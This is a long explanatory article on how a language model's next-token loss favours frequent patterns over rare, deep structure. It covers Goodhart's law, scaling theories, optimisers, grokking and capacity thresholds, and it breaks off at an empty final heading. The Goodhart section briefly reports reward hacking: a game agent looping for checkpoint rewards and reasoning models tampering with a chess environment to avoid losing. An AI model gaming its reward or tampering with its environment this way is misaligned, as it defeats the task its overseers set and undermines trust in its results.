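# How a training loss that rewards common patterns shapes what a language model learns

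## What does a training loss reward, and how does Goodhart's law apply to it?

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to lower the training objective, or loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the model's predictions match a very large body of text. They use the loss as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for their real goal of a model with knowledge, reasoning and useful answers.

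The loss is also an average over text, so a pattern that improves many predictions counts for more than one that improves few, regardless of how much those predictions matter to a human reader. Some researchers infer that models learn common surface patterns early and well, but learn rare, deep structure late, badly or not at all. Others reply that a model eventually learns all the easy patterns, and can then lower its loss only by learning about what produced the text.

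### From text to a number

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Next-token prediction trains a model to give high probability to each next token, given the text before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what this can teach. A model that fills in the last word of a sentence about the square root of 4 has learned some arithmetic, and one that names the writer of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a literary fact. In the same way, a model that meets many sentences in which "he" refers to a professor may learn that professors are men.

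At each position the model receives the true text so far and gives its probabilities. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text with $T$ predictions, this is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the sentence "Einstein was born in Ulm", with each word treated as one token, a model might give "born" a probability of 1/4, "in" 1/2 and "Ulm" 1/64. Its losses on those words would be 2, 1 and 6 bits, an average of 3. If the model had learned the birthplace and gave "Ulm" a probability of 1/2, its loss on that word would fall to 1 bit and its average to about 1.3. The formula gives "Ulm" no extra weight for being informative, so reducing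 the loss on a comma by one bit lowers the average as much as reducing the loss on a fact by one bit.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that cross-entropy has no explicit penalty for wrong tokens, which lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. The loss is the same whether the probability not given to the correct token goes to "Munich" or to "banana".

After each prediction, training discards the model's guess and supplies the true token for the next prediction, a method called teacher forcing. The model therefore never has to continue from its own errors during training, though it must do so later, when it generates text from its own output. Gradient descent computes how the loss on a batch of text would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each token makes a small contribution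 to these adjustments, and contributions that recur across the text accumulate.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) restates the textbook identity that the expected loss equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence of the model from the data. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. No model can remove it, so the expected loss cannot go below it. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those of the text. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that exactly reproduces the statistics of the corpus, including its errors, and it rewards truth only to the extent that the corpus contains it.

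Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge corpus, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they tune the model on example answers, usually with the same cross-entropy loss, and then with rewards for preferred or correct outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same sequence, with pretraining on web text, other public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then post-training to make the model an assistant. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) attributes many of the final capabilities to pretraining and describes the later stages as mostly raising the chance of a useful answer on the first try. If so, whatever the pretraining loss gives little weight to is hard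 to add later. On the other side, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models and found that as a base model grew more confident, the probability of the right answer did not reliably rise, while after post-training it generally did.

### Goodhart's law on text that nobody can change

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) open their mathematical treatment with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. They distinguish four ways this happens (regressional,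 extremal, causal and adversarial), some of which apply to a language model's loss much more than others.

The regressional variant needs only an imperfect measure. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the candidates with the highest proxy scores then selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. If goal and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate four points above average on the proxy is, in expectation, only two points above average on the goal. This variant fully applies to the loss. One model may beat another because it predicts website boilerplate better, so a developer who chooses by loss selects for skill at boilerplate as well as for knowledge. More optimisation still helps, but by less than the score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants,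 fairly objects that the original law hardly seems to be about this effect at all.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings works in ordinary weather but fails in a gale. Similarly, a link between a language model's loss and its usefulness seen at one scale of training may not hold after much more training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it did not. The researchers compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the model kept improving on every task they tested. After tuning,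 however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and performed at the level of the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the weights more fragile. In smaller models trained for the purpose, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer the pretraining had run. A seven-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the link can fail, but it is unclear how often it does in large models.

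*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of gap between the loss and what developers want. It measures how often the model makes a response from the data at least $N$ times too unlikely, a quantity it calls the coverage profile. Developers can draw $N$ answers and keep the best, but this works only if good answers are not too improbable. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's average divergence from the data fell steadily during training while its coverage at times got worse. The average can improve even as some responses become far too unlikely, and these can include rare good answers. However, the paper also proves that, under its assumptions, next-token prediction tends towards good coverage, and gets there faster than the loss would suggest.

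Causal Goodhart effects occur when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. A developer could similarly lower the loss by filling the corpus with repetitive text or by changing how the software splits text into tokens. Because tokenisation affects perplexity, which is the loss in exponential form, Jurafsky and Martin warn against using perplexity to compare models with different tokenisers. Once the corpus and tokeniser are fixed, training cannot lower the loss in these ways, because gradient descent changes only the weights. But the corpus and tokeniser stay fixed only within one training run. Current models generate some of the text used to train later ones, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses this kind of feedback loop as performativity.

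The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires another agent with its own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people in India to breed cobras. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions determine what gets scored. Maier and colleagues cite an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race, and reasoning models that tampered with a chess environment when they could not win by legal play. This cannot happen in pretraining on fixed text, because the model's output cannot change the next word of a web page. The model can lower its loss only by giving that word more probability. People can still game a model after it has been trained. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a prediction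 rule fitted to clean data whose later subjects alter their inputs, at a cost, to get a more favourable prediction.

On fixed text, the regressional and extremal variants still apply, as does a failure in which the model predicts the right token by an easier method than the intended one. It is harder to say how much harm follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimising the measure further can damage the goal instead of merely ceasing to help. Maier and colleagues regard the damaging case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and argue from this that continued optimisation leads to loss of control, though they concede that nobody can observe the tail. For the pretraining loss alone, the default looks milder because the optimum is a faithful imitation of human text, which may disappoint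 the model's developers but is far from the opposite of what they wanted.

### Rare is not the same as deep

The debate often confuses a pattern's use frequency with its depth. Use frequency is the share of training tokens on which knowing the pattern improves the prediction. Depth depends on how many steps the pattern takes to apply and how much it explains. A model can identify a shallow regularity from nearby tokens or surface form in a few steps, while deep structure is a rule, procedure or hidden cause that takes several steps to apply and explains many different cases.

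| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | A stock phrase: "much" after "thank you very" | Agreement between words: "the keys to the old cabinet *are*", where the verb follows "keys" and not the nearer noun |
| Rare | The birthday of an obscure person | A seldom-used proof technique |

Depth is a matter of degree, and agreement is much less deep than the proof technique. The table still helps separate problems with rarity from problems with depth. A model that gets an obscure birthday wrong has shown trouble with rare facts, but the error isn't evidence about its reasoning, because no one can work out a birthday by reasoning. A deep rule can also be common even when each instance of it is rare. A particular product of two six-digit numbers may never occur in the corpus, but multiplication is useful in many places. The worry is most serious for structures in the bottom right-hand corner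 of the table, which are hard to apply and seldom help with prediction.

The idea that a training loss rewards common patterns combines three claims. The mildest is that rare structure gets little weight in the loss, which follows almost directly from how the loss is calculated. A bolder claim is that training does not find the structure, even when the model could represent it. The third is that the model has the structure but does not use it when it answers. One can test the first claim by measuring how many bits a pattern saves, the second by retraining with more examples of it, and the third by drawing many answers from the same model to see whether a good one turns up. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows why the last two claims are easy to confuse. It analyses a simple model pretrained on a mixture in which long, worked-out demonstrations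 are scarce. The model fails to generalise during pretraining, although it is capable of learning the long demonstrations. Someone who looked only at its typical answers would conclude that it had learned nothing from them.

### Three ways to miss the objective

A trained model also falls short of its own loss, quite apart from whether the loss was a good proxy. Maier and colleagues use the standard decomposition from statistical learning theory. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f_c$ the best that the chosen architecture and size can represent, $f_s$ the one within that class that best fits the actual training sample, and $\hat f$ the model that training delivers. With the loss $L$ measured on the whole population of text and not just the sample,

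$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_s)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(f_s)-L(f_c)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_c)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

Approximation error arises when the model is too small or has the wrong form. A model that can capture only part of what the text contains gets the lowest loss by leaving out whatever saves the fewest bits.

Estimation error comes from having a finite sample. Chen and colleagues give the simplest example, an event with a small, fixed probability. If that probability is one in a thousand and the sample has a thousand draws, there is a 37% chance that the event never appears. The best fit to the sample then gives the event a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite the first time it occurs. A larger model would not help, because the sample contains no examples of the event.

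Optimisation error is the gap left when training stops short of the best fit, either because compute runs out or because gradient descent settles on another solution. Maier and colleagues treat all three terms as zero or more, but this one can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a model that fits the sample worse and new text better. For rare and deep structure, optimisation error is the hardest of the three to diagnose, since a model may be large enough and see enough examples but still not learn the procedure.

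## How much does a rare pattern count in the loss, and when is it learned?

Because the loss is an average over tokens, a pattern's effect on it is the product of its use frequency $f$ and the average number of bits $s$ that it saves on the tokens where it helps. Learning it lowers the mean loss by

$$\Delta L = f \times s$$

Suppose learning a habit of style, such as the comma after "however", lowers the loss by 0.1 bit on 1 token in 1,000. The mean loss then falls by 0.0001 bits. Learning a step in a specialised kind of proof might lower the loss by 5 bits, making the right token 32 times as probable, but on only 1 token in 10 million. The mean loss then falls by 0.0000005 bits. The habit counts 200 times as much in the loss as the proof step, though few developers would consider it more valuable.

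The ratio holds only at one moment in training, because how much the loss can fall depends on what the model can already predict. Once the model has learned to predict the comma, it can't reduce its loss there any further, but it can still reduce its loss on the proof step by 5 bits. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million separate tokens for models from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they added little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens on which the models still lost 5 to 10 bits. How often a model encounters a rare pattern also depends on the size of the corpus. The Pythia models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so a skill that helps on 1 token in 10 million would help about 30,000 times.

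### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues built a theory of scaling laws on this kind of arithmetic. Scaling laws are the regular curves along which the loss falls as developers add weights, data or training steps. The theory assumes that what a model learns comes in separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which the researchers call quanta, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model acquires the most useful first. The use frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most used skill helps on a share of tokens equal to

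$$p_k = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how steeply the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes them add up to one. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth skill helps a hundredth as often as the first.

For simplicity, let each token depend on exactly one skill. The model's loss on such a token is $b$ before it learns the skill and a smaller number $a$ afterwards. A model that has the $n$ most used skills then has the mean loss

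$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k$$

The final sum is the combined frequency of all the skills the model still lacks. An integral approximates it well and gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The part of the loss that learning can remove is therefore a power law in the number of skills $n$. Deriving a law for weights, data or steps from this requires an assumption about how each limits $n$.

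| What is scarce | Assumption | Skills learned | Removable loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $N$ | Every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $C$ | $N/C$ | $\propto N^{-\alpha}$ |
| Data, $D$ | Every skill needs the same number of examples, $\tau$ | $\propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ |
| Training steps, $S$ | The steps needed for a skill grow as $1/p_k$; the first takes $T$ | $(S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $\propto S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ |

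The data row depends on which skill is the last to reach $\tau$ examples. A corpus of $D$ samples contains about $Dp_k$ uses of skill $k$, so the last skill learned, $n$, satisfies $Dp_n=\tau$. The loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because each new skill is rarer than the one before, so the model needs more text to see enough examples of it, even though it takes up no more parameters. Across six sizes of Pythia model, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083. With that value, halving the removable loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters or 8,500 times as much data.

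The researchers tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 versions of one puzzle. The network receives a string of 100 bits and must output whether the number of ones in three positions is odd or even. The three positions differ between versions, and extra bits identify the version. The most common version appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Small networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency, and their mean loss fell along the predicted curves as the researchers increased width, data or training time. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting weights influenced which versions it learned. Every version used three positions, so the experiment isolates the effect of frequency well but gives no evidence about rare skills that are also harder to learn.

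### Sudden gains under a smooth curve

The network's loss on each version of the puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly. These drops came at different times, so the average loss over all 500 versions fell smoothly.

The same could happen in a language model without anyone noticing. A skill that saves 2 bits on 1 token in 10,000 lowers the mean loss by 0.0002 bits, whether the model learns it in an hour or over a month. That drop is too small to see on a loss curve at about 3 bits, and thousands of such drops spread over a training run would look like steady progress. A developer who watches only the loss can therefore tell that the model is improving, but not which skills it has gained.

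Evidence that real skills arrive this way is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the sizes of Pythia model. For some tokens it dropped sharply once, but for most it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, predicting most tokens must draw on several skills. The researchers had only one training run per size and concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise. They also note that other researchers have suggested many apparent jumps come from the choice of test score. For example, if a test requires ten correct tokens in a row and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of passing rises from 11% to 60%.

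### How well the theory fits language

To look for quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose losses would push the model's weights in similar directions, reasoning that such tokens probably rely on the same internal machinery. Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result supports the theory only weakly. The sample also contained only tokens that a very small model already predicted well, so it shows little about rare patterns.

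The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth process might explain the curves more simply. They also note that in their theory, parameters and data separately limit the number of skills, whereas in practice a larger model learns more from the same data. They add that the theory treats skills as independent, though some may depend on others.

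*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) partly fixes the treatment of parameters and data with a formula in which a shortage of either gradually reduces the number of skills. The paper presents the formula as a convenient interpolation because it does not follow from the original assumptions.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network trained with certain modern optimisers learns skills at a steady pace. The hundredth skill then takes about 100 times as long to arrive as the first, compared with about 630 times as long under the quantization model with $\alpha$ at 0.4. A rare skill is still learned after the more common ones, but its rarity causes no further delay. The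 steady pace appears to match published scaling laws better, although the paper does not present the Domino model as a full account of scaling.

Other theories derive scaling laws directly from the statistics of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which says that the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. It gives the assumptions needed to derive power laws for the growth of vocabulary, the entropy of text and finally a model's loss. Why the entropy of language should follow a power law remains an open question. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how the amount of training data affects loss from how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how fast uncertainty about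 the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and Llama-style models on two text collections. A smooth scaling curve is therefore poor evidence for quanta in particular, because a theory without discrete skills can also predict it.

### General rules pool the frequency of their cases

The arithmetic of frequency and bits seems to count against deep structure, but a general rule such as multiplication collects frequency from every case it covers. If case $i$ appears with frequency $f_i$, the rule has the use frequency

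$$f_{\text{rule}} = \sum_i f_i$$

Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. If 1 token in a million were the answer to such a sum, a corpus of 300 billion tokens would contain 300,000 sums, and each pair would appear 0.004 times on average. Memorising the answer for one pair would almost never help, while a procedure for addition would help with all 300,000 sums. The procedure therefore has far more weight in the loss, although it takes more steps to apply than a memorised answer.

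How often a surface form appears is therefore a poor guide to how often the structure behind it is used. The digit "7" is common, for example, but in some places only an unusual calculation can predict it. A deep structure has little weight in the loss when it has few cases of any kind, as with the seldom-used proof technique.

Pooling helps only if the model finds what the cases share. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, followed this process for English grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. They scored a model as correct if it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained both the detail and the context needed to judge it, then separated the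 pairs by whether that phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

In five grammatical categories, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on phrases they had seen than on phrases they had not. The delay was short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles. A sixth category, a form of determiner-noun agreement, showed no delay. The gap between seen and unseen phrases narrowed as training went on, as one would expect if the models first learned particular phrases and then a rule that covered them all.

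The researchers divided the sentence pairs at random 1,000 times and found that group size could not explain the delays. But this does not control for word frequency, and phrases that appear word for word in a corpus probably also contain more common words. The researchers also left out categories in which the models never reached 80% on unseen phrases, so the results cover only cases in which a rule spread and don't measure how often it fails to.

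### Which patterns come first

A pattern's simplicity, as well as its frequency, influences when a model learns it. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers at first rely on simple statistics of their inputs, such as averages and the correlations between pairs of values, and use more complicated relationships only later in training.

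Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the test to language. They generated one kind of artificial text in which each token appeared with its usual frequency but in random order, and another in which each token depended only on the one before it. They measured how well Pythia models predicted both kinds at different points in ordinary training. The loss reached a low point on the randomly ordered text first and on the other text somewhat later, both between about 64 and 256 training steps. The loss on the artificial text then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again afterward. Changing the random seed made very little difference.

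The rise in loss is hard to reconcile with a theory in which training only adds to a model's skills. One explanation is that the models had begun to rely on longer patterns, which the artificial text did not contain. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from text earlier in the same input. On this account, the models recovered the simple statistics by a more general method. Consistent with this, the largest Pythia model began to predict later parts of the artificial text better than earlier parts at about the time its loss started to fall again.

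Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison for more complex skills in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, fact extraction and linking pronouns to names, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was still 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one mostly code and the other mostly ordinary language. If frequency alone set the order, such different data would probably change it more. However, the agreement is this strong only when all models must reach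 the same fixed accuracy, and it is considerably weaker when each model is judged against its own best score.

The tasks included combinations of simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination emerged no earlier than its parts. This supports Michaud and colleagues' suspicion that skills depend on one another. A deep skill may therefore come late because its components must be learned first, even if it would already be useful. Having the components is not always enough. Liu and colleagues could predict a combined task's progress from tasks with similar internal representations, but their prediction errors grew in every model when they used only simple tasks.

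### How the optimiser treats rare tokens

The loss determines how much a pattern is worth, but the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, affects how fast a model learns it. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simplified problem. Each token type $k$ has its own weight $w_k$, which should shrink to zero, and its frequency $\pi_k$ multiplies its gradient. With a step size of $\eta$, plain gradient descent after $t$ steps gives

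$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

With $\eta = 1$, 100 steps remove over 99.99% of the error for a token with a frequency of 1 in 10, but only about 10% for a token with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. A much larger step size would speed up learning for the rare token but make training unstable on the common one.

Sign descent avoids the problem because it uses only the direction of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, behaves similarly because it rescales the step for each weight. In another simplified setting, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a token type is proportional to $1/(\pi_k t)$ under idealised gradient descent, but falls exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on the token's frequency.

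The researchers saw the same difference when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. In other experiments, gradient descent was still slow on rare classes when every step used the whole dataset, which ruled out the explanation that rare examples appear in too few training steps. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent, though this changes the objective.

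Each of these rare tokens contributes little to the average loss, but language has so many that together they make up a large share of the text. Slow progress on them therefore slows the improvement in the average, so developers had a reason to adopt better optimisers even without any special interest in rare knowledge. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), finds that sign descent handles large vocabularies better than gradient descent when token frequencies fall as slowly as Zipf's law or more slowly, but worse when they fall more steeply. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, does better than Adam on rare associations.

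All of this concerns rare tokens, but the output of a rare skill may consist of common tokens. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam could also help a model learn rarely used rules if particular weights encode them, but they did not test this.

### Grokking

A model can also fit its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues described this effect, called grokking, in 2022, after training a small network for many passes over a set of algorithmic problems. The network soon answered the training problems correctly, but its accuracy on new ones rose only much later. Anyone who had stopped the training early would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

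Pretraining is different, because a language model usually reads most of its text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a selection of specialised subnetworks. The study counted a training sample as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. It then matched groups of these samples with similar benchmark questions and compared the timing. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching text had levelled off. The delay differed between groups, and the model took longer to generalise from material it memorised later. It also had to memorise many more samples before its accuracy improved on mathematics and code than on common-sense questions.

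During the delay, the routes that different inputs took through the subnetworks became more similar. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from storing samples separately to using structure the samples share. If so, a model can keep finding deeper regularities in text after its loss on that text has almost stopped falling.

Muckatira and colleagues object that Li and colleagues measured accuracy only after further tuning, so pretraining alone may not explain the delay. Li and colleagues also concentrated on benchmark questions that the model came to answer reliably before pretraining ended, and Muckatira and colleagues kept only grammatical categories that eventually passed 80%. Both studies can therefore measure how late a model generalises, but not how often it fails to generalise at all.

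### Timing or end point?

In the quantization model, a skill's place in the order affects only when it is learned, as long as the language model has enough room and the supply of text never ends. Any skill with a frequency above zero eventually reaches the required number of examples. In the proof for gradient descent, the loss on a rare token type also approaches zero, but more slowly than the loss on a common one. The grammar results fit this view, as does the finding by Ruzzetti and colleagues, cited by Muckatira and colleagues, that word popularity has only a small effect on how well fully trained models perform grammatical tasks.

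But real training runs end, so a skill that would take too long to learn is never learned. If a skill needs 1,000 examples, a corpus of 300 billion tokens is enough to learn skills that help predict 1 token in 300 million, and a corpus fifty times larger is enough for those that help with 1 in 15 billion. The model doesn't learn rarer skills, however valuable they would be to a user. More text or a better optimiser can let a model learn rarer skills, but neither helps if the model has no capacity left to store them.

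Early learning can also reduce the reward for later learning. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to common sums, and these account for 90% of the sums in its corpus. A procedure for addition would then save bits on only the remaining 10%. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used, the procedure now takes ten times as long to learn, and training may end before the model learns it.

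## When does a model leave rare knowledge out altogether?

Rarity can prevent a model from learning something, not just delay it, even when the model has many repetitions and enough room to store it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of this. In one case, a small model was trained on each of 320,000 short biographies about 3,000 times and still scored close to chance on questions about them, although by a standard estimate it could have stored them all.

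### Biographies mixed into web text

Developers usually build a training corpus mainly from web pages and add small amounts of denser material. In the corpus for OLMo 2, an open model, web pages supply over 95% of the tokens and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. To measure how much a model learns from such a small share, Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A program wrote these facts into sentences, choosing among five templates for each fact and shuffling the sentences every time a biography appeared. The researchers trained Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, on mixtures of biographies and web text. To test a fact, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact answer as correct.

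The model in the table has 70 million weights and trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

In a model with 410 million weights trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy jumped more sharply, from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero for models up to a critical size, then quickly rose above 60% for larger ones. That critical size was larger when the share was smaller. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights also showed a jump as the share rose, though in much shorter runs with fewer biographies. The loss on the biographies changed abruptly too, so the strict test of exact answers did not create the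 effect.

Longer training barely helped at a share of 20%, even when Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-weight model's training sixteenfold, to 512 billion tokens, and each biography appeared about 3,000 times. At shares above 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice the steps predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

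Lack of room is an unlikely explanation. The five facts about each person contain about 46 bits of information, so the facts about all 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can store roughly 2 bits per weight, so this model could store about 140 million bits.

A model can miss a simple procedure as completely as it misses a set of facts. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They then mixed the collection with general web text. Accuracy on new slope problems showed the same jump, staying near zero until the share of mathematics, or the size of the model, passed a critical value. Above that value the model had learned more than a list of answers, since in one run it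 trained on fewer than 5% of the about 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of a random test set. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, the 70-million-weight model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples.

### Filling a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps as the solution to a knapsack problem, in which someone must fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable load. If the items can be divided, the best method is to pack those with the most value per unit of space first. Here the bag's size is the model's capacity, $M$ bits, and an item's value is how much it lowers the mean loss.

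A fact's exposure frequency, $f$, is the share of tokens whose prediction depends on that fact, however the text words it. If knowing the fact saves $s$ bits each time, it lowers the mean loss by $f \times s$. But a random fact that saves $s$ bits also takes $s$ bits to store, so each bit of capacity spent on it lowers the loss by

$$\frac{f \times s}{s} = f$$

The length of a fact cancels out, so only its frequency determines whether it is worth storing. If all the facts in a corpus were equally common, each bit of capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount, and the loss would fall in a straight line, without a jump, as the model grew until it held them all.

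Web text is different because a model learns its most useful patterns first, so each further bit of capacity helps less. Suppose that the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law, $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the part that no model can remove and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The next bit of capacity then lowers this loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If facts make up a share $r$ of the corpus, and each fact has frequency $p$ within that share, its frequency in the whole corpus is $f = rp$. An ideal model starts to store facts only when

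$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Until then, every bit does more good on web text, and the model stores none of the facts, even if it has room for all of them. Beyond that point, each further bit of capacity goes to the facts, because they are all equally common and all now worth more than the next web pattern. The model therefore goes from knowing none to knowing all of them over a fairly small range of sizes. When $r$ is small, $1-r$ is close to 1, which gives the threshold frequency

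$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Suppose a fact helps on 1 token in 10 million, so using a bit of capacity to store it lowers the mean loss by 0.0000001 bits, and using the next bit for web text would lower the loss by twice as much. The model leaves the fact out. In a model ten times as large, with $\alpha$ at 0.283, the next bit used for web text lowers the loss by only about 1/19 as much as before, so the fact is worth storing. The quantization model implies the same power law for the frequency of the rarest skill that fits, though it assumes that all skills take up equal space.

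The missing facts are therefore approximation error, and training a model of that size for longer on the same mixture cannot bring them back.

### Measuring the threshold

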